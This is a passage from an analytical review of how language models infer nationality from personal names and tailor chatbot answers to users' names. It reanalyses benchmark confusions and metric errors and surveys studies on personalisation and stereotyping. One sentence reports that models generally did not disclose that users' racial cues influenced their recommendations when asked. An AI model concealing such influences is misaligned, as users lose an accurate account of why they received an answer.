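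Current models still split most names into multiple tokens. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, ran nearly 500,000 first names from Florida's voter register through 12 tokenizers. Only 4,052 names were single tokens in all 12. The number of single-token names ranged from about 5,000 in DeepSeek's tokenizer to 20,000 in Aya's, so even Aya's splits 96% of the names.

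The differences between groups remained when Nayeem and Rafiei controlled for a name's length and its frequency in Florida. The odds of being a single token in at least one tokenizer were 0.42 times as high for names typical of Black voters as for those typical of White voters, 0.47 times for Hispanic names and 1.55 times for Asian names. The use of Florida frequencies may explain part of this, because tokenizers learn from text written all over the world, where an Asian name that is rare in Florida can be very common.

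### Whether splitting changes what a model does

Rare names are more often split into several tokens, and they are also more often the names of minorities, so it is hard to tell whether a model responds to the splitting or to the group. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, separated the two by comparing names that differ in only one of these respects. They gave a fine-tuned BERT multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, changed the name of the person involved, and recorded which wrong answers it chose. The pattern of errors differed between Black and White women's names even when all of them were single tokens. It also differed between Black women's names that were single tokens and those split into three, so both factors mattered. The results were weaker for GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which use a different kind of tokenizer. "Nancy", for example, is one token in BERT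 but two in the others.

Nayeem and Rafiei ran a similar test on newer models, using 200 single-token names and 200 names of two or three tokens, with demographic group, length and frequency kept about equal. They placed the names in short scenarios, such as a job application or a medical assessment, and measured at a middle layer how strongly the model associated each name with adjectives that suit the scenario. In Qwen3-4B, the single-token names produced stronger associations in all four scenarios. The difference was tiny in Llama-3.1-8B and inconsistent in Ministral-3-3B.

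Single-token names were also more strongly associated with words like "worried" and "ill" in the medical scenario, so this wasn't a simple preference for common names. At the model's output, the differences for hiring and medical concern had reversed. Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that splitting names is the only cause, because they couldn't observe how often each name appeared in each model's training data.

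That frequency may matter more than the number of tokens. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) tested how well models pick out names, foods and other items from a text to answer a question. In Arabic, accuracy on names rose gradually with the number of times they occurred in the training text. Across all kinds of items, models did best on those that occurred roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times and had trouble with both rarer and more common ones. The study suggests that the trouble with more common items comes from words with several meanings. Many Arabic names, such as Karim ("generous"), are also ordinary words.

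None of these studies asked a model to name a country, so they don't show whether splitting a name makes its origin harder to infer. It may not, because a piece like "ovich" is useful evidence by itself, and the n-gram classifiers work entirely with such pieces. Splitting also doesn't seem to prevent a model from recognising someone, since GPT-4.1-mini seems to have recognised Matharu even though his name is almost certainly several tokens. Sorting Inoshita's test names by number of tokens, and by how often they appear in web text, would show which of the two makes a difference.

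### Origin in a model's activations

As a model processes a name, each layer produces activations, lists of numbers that represent the text so far. Researchers test whether these contain information about the person's origin by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the origin from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that information, though the model may not be using it.

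The highest score comes from *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026), a study of academic writing in which the prompt gave the model a persona with a nationality. A probe at layer 18 identified the nationality 96.8% of the time, against 49.9% when the labels were shuffled. Because the prompt supplied the nationality, this result shows that the model kept track of it, but not that the model could infer it from a name.

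Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, trained probes for race and ethnicity on three models with seven or eight billion parameters, then checked which words in each model's vocabulary best matched each probe. In Mistral-7B, the matches for "Latino" included Mexico, Salvador, Colombia and Chile, and those for "Asian" included China, Korean and Taiwan, so the probes for race partly detected country of origin. In Llama-3.1-8B, one neuron (a single unit in a layer) mostly promotes Chinese surnames and other parts of names: Li, Huang, Wang, Dong and yuan. This suggests that the model groups names by origin. But the researchers used texts that mention a group, a language or a country, so they didn't test whether a name alone activates the same neurons. The information was also spread over many neurons, and much of the biased behaviour remained when the researchers reversed the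 effect of the most relevant ones.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to Gemma-3-12B, a Google model. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. The model approved both groups at the same rate, but the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer until near the final layer.

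Activations tend to get larger in later layers anyway, so the growth is weaker evidence than Tripathy and Buckmann's intervention. They added a scaled-up version of the difference to the model's middle layers, which reversed nearly all the decisions in one direction but had little effect in the other. So the trace left by a name contains information that can affect a decision, even if it normally doesn't. They couldn't link the difference to any single interpretable feature. The experiment covers 30 names and two American racial groups, and doesn't show whether a model would separate, say, Kenyans from Ugandans in the same way.

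To detect country of origin, researchers would need to train a probe on names in text that gives no other clue. Recombined names would suit this too, because the probe couldn't learn to detect stored facts about particular people. Researchers could then apply the probe to real people's names at each layer. If it classified Santokh Singh Matharu as Indian in the early layers and Kenyan in the later ones, that would be good evidence that the model first inferred his origin from his name and then retrieved facts about him.

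## Which countries get mistaken for which

GPT-4.1-mini got 1,831 of the benchmark's 7,534 names wrong when asked directly for a nationality. The table below shows its ten most frequent confusions, as listed by Inoshita, with counts for two other methods. Each nationality in the table has 80 test names. Where a pair is missing from a method's top ten, the table gives the highest count that pair could have had.

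| Correct label | Wrong answer | GPT-4.1-mini, asked directly | GPT-4.1-mini, recalling namesakes | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | British | 67 | 53 | ≤ 19 |
| Tamil | Indian | 60 | 66 | ≤ 19 |
| Welsh | British | 46 | 43 | ≤ 19 |
| Uruguayan | Argentine | 29 | ≤ 13 | ≤ 19 |
| Belarusian | Russian | 25 | 16 | 25 |
| Cuban | Mexican | 24 | ≤ 13 | ≤ 19 |
| Jamaican | American | 24 | 14 | ≤ 19 |
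| Taiwanese | Chinese | 22 | 15 | ≤ 19 |
| Australian | American | 22 | 16 | ≤ 19 |
| Paraguayan | Argentine | 22 | ≤ 13 | ≤ 19 |

These ten pairs account for 19% of GPT-4.1-mini's errors, and in every pair the model mistakes a smaller population for a larger one. XLM-RoBERTa's ten most common pairs account for only 5% of its 4,242 errors, and they include mistakes in both directions. The model labeled 20 Austrians as German and 20 Germans as Austrian.

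The prior probably explains this difference. XLM-RoBERTa trained on equal numbers of German and Austrian names, so a name that fits both is equally likely to be either. GPT-4.1-mini learned from text about the world, where there are about 13 Argentines for every Uruguayan. If the same share of people in each country have a name, a person with that name has a 93% chance of being Argentine in the world, but only a 50% chance in the benchmark.

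XLM-RoBERTa also tended to label Peruvians, Ecuadorians and other Latin Americans as Mexican. Inoshita attributes this to the high frequency of Mexican names in the training data. But under the benchmark's cap, Mexican, Peruvian and Ecuadorian had 640 training names each, so the cause must be something else, perhaps the pre-training text.

The percentages in Inoshita's charts of confusions among 15 nationalities seem to leave out every name that the model assigned to a country outside the chart. The chart for XLM-RoBERTa shows that it classified 29% of Chileans as Basque. That would be 23 of the 80 Chilean names, enough for second place among the model's ten most common confusions, but the pair isn't on that list. The omission also makes GPT-4.1-mini look more accurate than it is. Its chart shows at least 82% accuracy for Belarusians, but the model classified 25 of the 80 Belarusian names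 as Russian, so it can't have got more than 69% right.

### English, Welsh and Tamil

The three largest confusions result more from the labels than from the model. Most English and Welsh people are British citizens, so "British" is a correct answer for their nationality. But the benchmark marks it wrong whenever "English" or "Welsh" appears more often in a person's Wikipedia categories. XLM-RoBERTa made these mistakes less often because it was trained on hundreds of examples of how the dataset uses each label.

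Tamils are an ethnic group who live mainly in southern India and Sri Lanka. The dataset has no Sri Lankan label, and "Tamil" may be the only word in a Sri Lankan Tamil's categories that Park's search recognised. Some of the 60 people are therefore probably Sri Lankans, for whom every permitted answer, including "Indian", is wrong.

If all 173 of these answers counted as correct, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy in this run would rise from 75.7% to 78.0%. That is a larger gain than it got from any of the elaborate prompting methods except recalling namesakes.

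In Inoshita's second study, GPT-4.1-mini classified 13 of about 58 Guineans as Australian when it recalled namesakes. This supports the suspicion that the "Guinean" label includes people from Papua New Guinea. Guinea, in West Africa, has little connection with Australia, but Australia administered Papua New Guinea until 1975, and many Papua New Guinean rugby players have careers in Australia.

### Larger neighbours

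Uruguayans, Paraguayans, Belarusians and Taiwanese have their own labels and states, so the model's answer is wrong in these cases. Many Uruguayan names are just as common in Argentina, and no method can tell the two nationalities apart from the name alone. Taiwanese names more often contain a clue. Jin Chao-chun's given name is hyphenated, which is common in Taiwanese spellings but unusual in mainland Chinese ones. GPT-4.1-mini correctly answered "Taiwanese" when asked to check its first guess, but "Chinese" when it recalled namesakes.

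Trained classifiers can also favour the larger country if their data are uneven. NameBERT, trained on academics' names, classifies "Y. Wang" as Chinese with a probability of 55%, close to the 56.5% of Y. Wangs in its data who work in China. Ming and colleagues consider this appropriate for studying populations, but it is appropriate only if researchers add up the probabilities, which would give about the right total. A researcher who counts only the top answers will record every Y. Wang as Chinese.

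### Groups within a country

The same thing happens to groups within a country. In January 2026, Dasanaike had five models classify samples from national voter rolls and compared the totals with census figures. The smallest model, GLM-4.7-Flash, gave the most extreme totals. It assigned 51.5% of Ugandans to the Baganda, who make up 16.5% of the population, and none to the Iteso, who make up 7%. In Nepal it assigned 64% to the Chhetri, against 16.6% in the census.

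Larger models were much closer on these groups (GPT-4o put the Chhetri at 19.2%), but they still missed some minorities. In Armenia, 1.2% of people are Yezidis, members of a Kurdish-speaking religious minority. Gemini 3 Flash put their share at 1.0%, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.2 identified none. The sample had at most 1,000 names, so this is a difference of about ten people. The evidence is firmer for the Mapuche, an Indigenous people who make up 9.9% of Chileans. Gemini put their share at 4.0% and GPT-4o at 5.2%, though GLM-4.7 came close to the census with 9.6%.

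Errors can cancel out in these totals, so a model can get a group's share right while misidentifying individuals. A share near zero is more informative, because the model must have missed nearly everyone in the group.

### Shared languages and former colonies

Colonial rule left many countries with names from the same language, and models often assign these names to the best-known country that uses the language. For English names, that country is now usually the United States rather than Britain. GPT-4.1-mini classified 24 Jamaicans and 22 Australians as American, and when it recalled namesakes, it also classified 16 Irish and 16 Welsh people as American.

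For Spanish names, the benchmark can't show whether a model would choose the former colonial power, because "Spanish" isn't a permitted answer. If it were, some of the 24 Cubans classified as Mexican might have been classified as Spanish instead. French and Portuguese are permitted, and models wrongly choose both. GPT-4.1-mini classified Guy Joseph Bonnet, a nineteenth-century Haitian general, as French when it recalled people with the same name. XLM-RoBERTa classified 21 Brazilians as Portuguese.

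When a Jamaican has an ordinary English name, the name contains no evidence that would support a better guess. Francis Zé's name does contain evidence of his origin, since XLM-RoBERTa correctly identified him as Cameroonian. GPT-4.1-mini either missed that evidence or gave more weight to his French given name. Names from different countries can also resemble each other by accident. When asked to check its first guess, GPT-4.1-mini identified Junior Paulo, a Samoan, as Brazilian. Paulo is the form of Paul in both Samoan and Portuguese.

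### Diasporas

Language models often assign people whose families migrated the nationality of their ancestors. They have labeled the Kenyan Santokh Singh Matharu as Indian, the Brazilian Carina Damm as German, and the Cuban Claudio Nasco as Italian. Nobody knows how common this is, because the errors are spread over many pairs of countries and never appear in a list of the ten most frequent mistakes.

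They are also errors only about nationality. "Indian" is a fair answer for a user who wants to know which country Matharu's family came from, but the benchmark scores it the same as an answer with no basis.

A model that recalls namesakes can make the reverse error, assigning someone the nationality of a country where people with similar names have settled. In Inoshita's second study, this happened to Riad Hammadou and to Mohammed Muftawu, a Ghanaian whom GPT-4.1-mini classified as German.

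### Are the errors near misses?

Inoshita concludes that language models make "near-miss" errors, choosing the right region even when the country is wrong, while trained classifiers are more often far off. The evidence is that GPT-4.1-mini's answers fell in the right region for 86.2% of names and XLM-RoBERTa's for 66.8%. These figures include the correct answers, so only the wrong ones can test the claim:

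| | GPT-4.1-mini | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Right nationality | 5,703 | 3,292 |
| Wrong nationality, right region | 788 | 1,743 |
| Wrong nationality, wrong region | 1,043 | 2,499 |
| Share of wrong answers in the right region | 43% | 41% |

A wrong answer picked at random would fall in the right region about 9% of the time, so both models do make near misses. But the difference between them is small enough to be chance, and it depends on the overlapping labels. Without the English, Welsh and Tamil confusions, GPT-4.1-mini's share falls to 37% (615 of 1,658). None of those pairs is in XLM-RoBERTa's top ten, so removing them could not lower its share below about 40%.

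The language model makes fewer errors of every kind. It put 14% of all names in the wrong region, against 33% for XLM-RoBERTa. The lower rate matters to anyone who only needs a rough location, but it doesn't show that the model's mistakes are more sensible.

Inoshita's second study gives the same breakdown for seven methods but interprets it the opposite way. It attributes "a strong tendency to confuse similar nationalities" to the trained classifiers, because such confusions make up 20% to 24% of all their answers, compared with 8% to 13% for the language model. This comparison has a similar flaw, since a method that makes more errors will also have more near misses. For all seven methods, between 38% and 43% of wrong answers are in the right region.

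The examples in the first study don't support the claim either. Inoshita presents two names for which both models got the nationality wrong but GPT-4.1-mini supposedly got the region right. For the first, Matharu, GPT-4.1-mini mixed up Kenya and India, which aren't in the same region under any scheme. The second is José Manuel Hernández, a Guatemalan whom GPT-4.1-mini classified as Mexican. The benchmark groups Mexico with the United States and Canada, so the region is wrong here too. XLM-RoBERTa answered "Dominican", which the benchmark does put in the same region as Guatemalan.

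Seven of the ten pairs in each model's top-ten list are within the same region. Inoshita instead reports rates of 67% for GPT-4.1-mini and 60% for XLM-RoBERTa, perhaps because the calculation covered 15 pairs (10/15 and 9/15). In either case, a handful of frequent pairs is weak evidence about thousands of errors.

A shared region is also a crude test of whether a wrong answer is close. Mistaking a Canadian for an American counts as near, but mistaking a Jamaican or an Australian for an American counts as far, although the names may be identical. Grouping countries by the languages their names come from would make more sense. Ming and colleagues did something like this for GPT-5 by merging 99 countries into NamePrism's 39 groups, and in about 40% of GPT-5's errors, the wrong country was in the same group as the right one. Nobody has published the same figure for a trained classifier on the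 same names.

Only one argument for the original claim remains. GPT-4.1-mini gets most of the easy names right, so its remaining errors may be on harder names, where XLM-RoBERTa would be even further off. Comparing the two models only on names that both got wrong would test this.

### Common and rare nationalities

The next table gives accuracy for Inoshita's three groups of 33 labels, called the head, middle and tail. The last row comes from Inoshita's second study.

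| Method | Head | Middle | Tail | Drop from head to tail, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram SVM | 47.0% | 48.9% | 46.9% | 0 |
| LSTM | 40.7% | 41.2% | 35.9% | 5 |
| CNN | 43.9% | 42.5% | 38.3% | 6 |
| fastText | 28.1% | 26.1% | 20.1% | 8 |
| CANINE | 47.1% | 44.6% | 37.9% | 9 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 48.1% | 44.9% | 37.2% | 11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, few-shot | 74.9% | 71.7% | 70.8% | 4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, self-consistency | 79.1% | 75.2% | 72.8% | 6 |
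| GPT-4.1-mini, zero-shot | 79.4% | 74.7% | 72.5% | 7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, least-to-most | 66.3% | 59.1% | 59.0% | 7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, self-reflection | 80.8% | 76.7% | 73.4% | 7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, chain of thought | 74.7% | 68.4% | 66.0% | 9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, recalling namesakes (LAMA) | 83.9% | 80.6% | 79.6% | 4 |

How often a nationality appears in the dataset can't explain most of GPT-4.1-mini's zero-shot drop. Of the 6.9 points, 4.7 are lost between the head and the middle, and every label in those two groups has 800 names.

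The drop may reflect which labels happened to be in each group. GPT-4.1-mini got at least 67 English and 60 Tamil names wrong, compared with about 19 for an average label. If both labels were in the middle group, they alone would lower its accuracy by more than three points.

Most of the neural networks' drop in accuracy came between the middle and the tail, which do differ in their number of training names. Fewer examples are a plausible cause, though the tail has only about 15% fewer. Inoshita attributes the drop in XLM-RoBERTa and CANINE to pre-training on mostly European text. That may add to the effect, but the CNN and LSTM had no pre-training and also dropped by five or six points. The SVM's accuracy didn't drop at all. The first study calls this extremely high robustness, while the second says it merely reflects uniformly low performance.

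Asking the model to recall namesakes helped most for countries with few names in the dataset. Compared with self-reflection, it added 6 points for those countries and 3 for countries with many names. Inoshita takes this as evidence that the model knows famous people even from countries with few names in the dataset. But the model may equally have recognized the people in the test, since they are in Wikipedia.

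NameBERT provides better evidence about rare nationalities, because its least represented countries include some with fewer than 50 academics. Ming and colleagues report that, on names GPT-4o had accepted, the version trained only on real names was right 69.9% of the time for countries with at least 6,000 names and 48.2% of the time for countries with fewer.

### A macro-F1 that is too low

Inoshita's results are much worse in macro-F1. The language-model methods score only about 0.35 to 0.44 within the head and 0.26 to 0.31 within the tail. These figures can't be averages over the countries in each group, because the zero-shot method has a macro-F1 of 0.765 over all 99 labels. If it scored at most 0.44 in the head and 0.31 in the tail, it would need more than 1.5 in the middle group to reach that average, and the maximum is 1.

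The likely cause is a default setting in scikit-learn's *f1_score*, a function in the Python library that Inoshita used. It averages over every label that occurs in either the correct answers or the predictions. Suppose the head's 33 countries have an average F1 of 0.8, and the model's wrong answers name 33 countries from outside the head. Those countries have no correct names in the head, so each scores zero and pulls the average down:

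(33 × 0.8 + 33 × 0) / 66 = 0.40

A method that makes more errors will predict more outside countries, up to all 66, which would cut its score to a third. The trained classifiers' reported scores of 0.13 to 0.19 in the head are consistent with this. The tail could therefore have a lower macro-F1 than the head simply because the errors there are spread across more countries.

Ming and colleagues' scores have the same problem. On the names that GPT-4o accepted, NameBERT's macro-F1 is 0.416 overall but 0.336 in the head and 0.199 in the tail. Every country belongs to one of these two groups, so the overall score shouldn't be higher than both. Averaging only over the countries in each group, which scikit-learn allows, would give meaningful scores.

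### What a wrong guess does to the person

For most English people, being labelled "British" is harmless. A Tamil or Welsh person may mind more when a model names the state they live in instead of the group they identify with. A count based on such answers would include hardly any Tamils, however many there really were.

People from small countries are also undercounted, and those who are still counted may not be typical. On the benchmark's figures, GPT-4.1-mini would label more than a third of Uruguayans as Argentine, and those it still identified as Uruguayan would mainly have distinctive or famous names. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) explains that the predicted group also takes on some of the characteristics of the people wrongly placed in it, which tends to make real differences between groups look smaller. Labeling Taiwanese people as Chinese is also a political matter,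 since Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China and most Taiwanese reject that claim.

When a model gives someone the nationality of a former colonial power, it can hide the people that a study of minorities is meant to count. A university that counted Francis Zé as French would understate its number of African researchers. Older tools make comparable mistakes with race. Pipal and colleagues cite a survey of 19,924 scholars in which the tools' guesses about race were wrong most often for Black and Filipino scholars. Many Black Americans have English surnames and many Filipinos have Spanish ones, so names are a poor guide to race for both groups.

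People from a diaspora have the opposite problem, because their names get them mistaken for foreigners in their own countries. A system that relied on Matharu's name would list his nationality as Indian. Better data on names wouldn't correct this, because his name does come from India. Someone who needs to know his nationality has to ask him or look it up.

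## Chatbot answers that change with the user's name

Someone with a Korean name who asks a chatbot for dinner ideas may get mostly Korean dishes. Users can't easily notice this cultural presumption because they don't see the answers that people with other names would get.

### How a name gets into the conversation

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, describes several ways a chatbot can learn a user's name. A user may paste in a résumé or mention their name early in a long conversation. Some chatbots, such as Inflection's Pi, ask for a first name. ChatGPT's memory feature stores facts about users for later chats, and the most common single entry was the user's name. Users can also write a profile of themselves in the settings. In October 2024, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

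However the name reaches the model, its effect is often visible only over many answers. When Eloundou and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 5 projects for "ECE", it sometimes suggested education projects and sometimes engineering ones, and the mix depended on the name. When they changed "5" to "some", that difference disappeared. So one answer, or even many answers to one question, is weak evidence that a name matters.

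### Testing names from 30 countries

In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) used 900 first names from the leaked Facebook data, the 30 most popular in each of 30 countries. They chose popular names partly because models more often keep them as single tokens, so the results may not apply to rare names.

Their questions were about food and drink, clothing, and traditions and rituals. They wrote some themselves, drawing on real chatbot conversations, and based the others on CANDLE, a database of statements about cultures. They removed the country names from the statements, grouped similar ones and had a language model turn each group into general questions. This produced 1,935 candidates, from which they kept only broad questions that didn't overlap. Judging by the number of answers they collected, the final list had about 20 questions.

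Each model first received the user's name and a request for help, then one of the questions, all in English. It answered each question five times for each name. The full test covered four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Aya-expanse-32B, Mistral-Nemo and a small DeepSeek model built on Llama. A shorter version, with 15 names per country, covered GPT-4o-mini. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025.

A larger Llama model then judged each of the 360,000 answers from the full test against all 30 countries. Its instructions were to focus on the first suggestion and to answer "no" if the suggestions came from several cultures. Two PhD students labelled 300 answers, and the judge agreed with them on 91%. Agreement was lower when the judge was told to consider every suggestion (84%) or only the greeting (79%).

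### Subtracting the default

Even without a name, the models' suggestions came disproportionately from countries such as the United States, Türkiye, China and Italy. On average, the judge flagged about 1.5% of these answers for each country, or about 45 flags per 100 answers across the 30 countries.

Pawar and colleagues subtract this default to isolate the effect of the name. For each country, model and topic:

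adjusted presumption = share of answers specific to the country, for users with names from there − share of answers specific to the country, with no name

Suppose the judge flags 230 of 1,000 clothing answers as Korean when the user has a Korean name, and 10 of 1,000 when there is no name. The adjusted presumption is 0.23 − 0.01 = 0.22, so the name led to 22 more Korean answers per 100.

The subtraction also removes some of the judge's mistakes. If the judge correctly flags a share s of the culture-specific answers and wrongly flags a share f of the others, a true difference d appears as d × (s − f). False alarms therefore make the difference look somewhat smaller, but they can't create one. This holds only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates with and without names. For example, it might be more likely to call suggestions Japanese when the answer begins by greeting Takashi.

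### Which names change the answers

Korean and Japanese names had particularly strong effects in Llama and Mistral-Nemo, and Russian and Indian names also led to many tailored answers. Overall, names affected Mistral-Nemo most, although it had the lowest default, and affected Aya and the DeepSeek model less. GPT-4o-mini showed a similar pattern, with high values for Japan, Korea, India and Türkiye.

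On average across all names, about 5% of answers became culture-specific, but the rates for Japan, Korea, India and the United States reached 20% to 35%. Questions containing the word "tradition" produced a disproportionate share of the tailored answers. This is understandable, since someone who asks about traditional food must have some tradition in mind, and the name may be the only clue to which one.

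Clothing showed the largest increase of the three topics. The published figures are 0.001 without a name and 0.05 with one, while Pawar and colleagues reported 0.071 and 0.121 in a March 2025 preprint. The increase is about five points in both versions, but it is a 70% rise in the preprint and a fiftyfold rise in the published version, probably because the judge became stricter about what to flag. For traditions, both versions give a rise from 0.061 to 0.098. The published numbers may be left over from the preprint, since 0.061 without a name is hard to reconcile with the published overall no-name figures of 0.009 to 0.018 for the four models.

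The countries with negative values also changed. In the preprint they were Ireland, Brazil and the Philippines. In the published results they include Switzerland, Canada and Sweden, particularly for Llama and Aya, but the published conclusion still cites names from the preprint's three countries as examples that lead to more varied and generic answers.

A negative value means that suggestions from a country were rarer with that country's names than with no name. It doesn't show that the model treated those people worse. The names may have pointed to another country, as Canadian first names often point to the United States, or they may have made the suggestions more varied, which is the preprint's explanation. Some negative values could also be chance. If the researchers asked each question five times without a name, the default for one model and topic comes from only about 33 answers, so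 one answer changes it by three percentage points. Negative values can't be large anyway, because a country with a default of 1% can't fall below −0.01.

### Names that several countries share

When several countries share a name, the suggestions usually favour one of them. These are the shares of answers specific to each country for some of the shared names:

| Name | Most frequent country | Other countries |
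|---|---|---|
| Mark | United States 10.1% | United Kingdom 5.6%, Ireland 3.0%, Canada 1.0% |
| Maria | Mexico 11.5% | United States 9.1%, Italy 9.0%, Spain 4.7%, Brazil 3.0%, Peru 2.0%, Portugal 0.8% |
| Ali | Türkiye 7.3% | Iran 4.7%, Morocco 3.5%, Egypt 2.2% |
| Jun | Japan 19.5% | China 10.1%, Philippines 2.8% |

An Egyptian called Ali is therefore more likely to get Turkish suggestions than Egyptian ones. Part of the American lead for Mark may be unrelated to his name, because models often make American suggestions by default and these figures don't appear to subtract them. Names shared between countries also led to fewer tailored answers than names found in only one country (4% against 7%).

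Pawar and colleagues also asked the models directly which countries a name could come from, and then which country was most likely. For 92.5% of Canadian names, the models listed Canada as a possibility but chose another country as the most likely. The figure was 55% for Brazil and the United Kingdom and 20% for Italy.

For 73% of shared names, the country the model guessed when asked directly was also the one its suggestions favoured most. The models tailored their answers to those names about 9% of the time, compared with 3% for names where the guess and the suggestions had no connection. This suggests that the models use much the same associations for both tasks, so their confusions between neighbouring countries probably carry over into their suggestions.

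### A service or a stereotype

Whether this tailoring is a fault depends partly on what counts as a good answer. Pawar and colleagues accept that suggesting sushi to a Takashi or tacos to a María can be welcome. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* notes that tailoring may make answers more useful on average, but that a name is an unreliable guide to who someone is.

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) treats tailoring answers to the user's culture as the goal. In its framework, a model estimates from the conversation how likely each cultural background is and weights its answer accordingly. There is some demand for this. In Cohere's survey *How users are impacted around the world by AI’s cultural gaps* (2026), many users reported inadequate answers because AI lacked cultural understanding, and some said that it had violated their cultural norms. Cohere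 sells multilingual models, so it has a commercial interest in this finding.

The case for tailoring answers to a user's name is strongest when a wrong guess does little harm. Suppose 80% of people with a certain name grew up with the cuisine associated with it. If a fitting suggestion is worth one point more than a generic one and a misplaced suggestion is worth two points less, tailoring gains 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points per answer on average. If the share is 60%, tailoring loses 0.2 points.

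Even when tailoring answers to users' names helps on average, it serves the same people badly each time, including adoptees, people who took a spouse's name, and the children and grandchildren of migrants. A chatbot that presumes Santokh Singh Matharu, a Kenyan, is Indian may do so whenever he asks about food, clothes or weddings. Pawar and colleagues argue that for people from diasporas, the repetition can itself become insulting. But he might well enjoy Punjabi food, and a model that tailored its answers to his nationality could be just as wrong about him.

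In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) distinguish personalisation from stereotyping by what the user has asked for. They sent seven models about 120,000 requests to recommend American universities or neighbourhoods. Some requests stated the user's race ("keep in mind, I am Black"), while others contained only hints, such as a dialect or volunteering for an organisation that serves Black communities. Explicit statements had the largest effect, but the hints about organisations and activities also shifted the recommendations towards places with more people of the user's race. The models generally did not disclose this influence when asked about it. The study did not test names, but on this view, a user who states their background in a request probably wants it considered, while a user whose name is simply stored in the chatbot's memory has expressed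 no such wish.

Ignoring identity doesn't produce a neutral answer either. Kantharuban and colleagues found that requests with no sign of the user's race received recommendations close to those for White users. The default in Pawar and colleagues' study also favours certain countries. Removing names would stop a chatbot from assuming that Takashi wants Japanese food, but the chatbot could still give everyone American and Italian suggestions.

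A further objection is that group information improves answers on average without capturing the individual. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models could predict 1,000 people's answers to 55 World Values Survey questions. A profile with details such as age, education and continent raised the correlation between GPT-5.1's predictions and people's real answers from 0.584 to 0.613. But for 81% of people, the predictions were closer to their group's typical answers than the person's own answers were, compared with a human baseline of 50%.

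Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, but someone who knows only a person's group can't do better on average than predict what is typical of that group. A name provides even less information than a profile, so a better model can't solve this problem by inferring more from the name. Replacing the profile with a conversation cut GPT-5.1's rate from 81% to 32%, but its predictions became slightly less accurate than those made with no information about the person.

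### What users say they want

In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues surveyed 1,200 Black and White Americans in April and May 2025 about 60 tasks. Two thirds wanted a personalised answer to "What should I make for dinner tonight?", the highest share for any task. Only 21% wanted one for two questions about computer code. The share was 57% for travel questions and 31% for legal ones.

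The two thirds who wanted personalisation may want a chatbot suggesting dinner to consider their allergies, budget or what they cooked yesterday, rather than their name. They answered questions about whether it should use race, gender, age or other characteristics, but not about names or national origin. Black participants and women wanted more use of demographic information, and worried more about stereotypes, than White participants and men did. Wang and colleagues call this a double bind, because a generic answer and a tailored one can both fail the same person.

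They also had 800 people put standard questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. The chatbots mostly personalised recommendations more than users wanted, but cuisine was an exception. Of the 387 ChatGPT users who got an answer, 378 had both Italian and Mexican food on their lists of five recommendations. Four had Ethiopian food on their lists, three Chinese and one Vietnamese. This suggests that tailoring in real use can be weaker than in tests that place a name directly before the question. However, all the participants were Black or White Americans, so the study can't show what someone with a Korean or Russian name would have received.

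More information about a user doesn't always help a model tailor its answers. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) used real conversations and human judgements, and found that models infer unreliable facts about users, treat too many of those facts as relevant and often produce answers that people don't prefer.

### Names compared with other cues

Many bias studies use a name to represent a group and treat the result as evidence of how a model responds to that group. Two large studies in 2026 tested whether other cues to the same identity lead to the same conclusions.

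*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues to a user's identity. Four were a name or an explicit statement of identity, placed in either the system prompt (the instructions that precede a chat) or the user's message. The other two were earlier conversations, written either by people or by a language model. The study tested gender, age and American racial groups, and collected over 10 million answers to 1,666 questions from seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1. The questions covered medical, legal and salary advice, moral disputes and political writing.

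Each cue had 24 comparisons, one for each combination of eight tasks and three kinds of identity. Names in the system prompt produced significant differences between groups in only one comparison, while conversations written by people did so in nine and explicit statements in the user's message in 20. A researcher who tested only one cue could therefore have found bias almost everywhere or almost nowhere, depending on the cue.

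Pawar and colleagues also put names in the system prompt but found clear effects, probably mainly because they asked different questions. Culture is relevant to what someone might wear to a wedding, but usually not to whether they should see a doctor about a symptom. The names also differed. Weeber and colleagues took five per group from North Carolina's voter register and didn't test countries of origin.

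Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice to Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2. They signalled that a user was Black or White, and male or female, through names, earlier conversations or explicit statements. For race they also used dialect, by translating the questions into African American English. For every question, they measured how far each cue moved the answer from the one given without any cue, then correlated these shifts:

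| Cues compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names for the same group, from different lists | 0.99 |
| Names for Black users and names for White users | 0.99 |
| Names and explicit statements, same group | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other cues, same group | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues, Black users | 0.49 |

Names for Black and White users produced shifts as similar to each other as those from different name lists, so most of the shift must come from adding a name at all. The high correlation between lists in the first row therefore doesn't show that they agree on the much smaller difference between the groups, and the choice of names may still matter. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a test of bias, replaces names with characteristics such as wrinkles, partly because findings depend on which names researchers choose.

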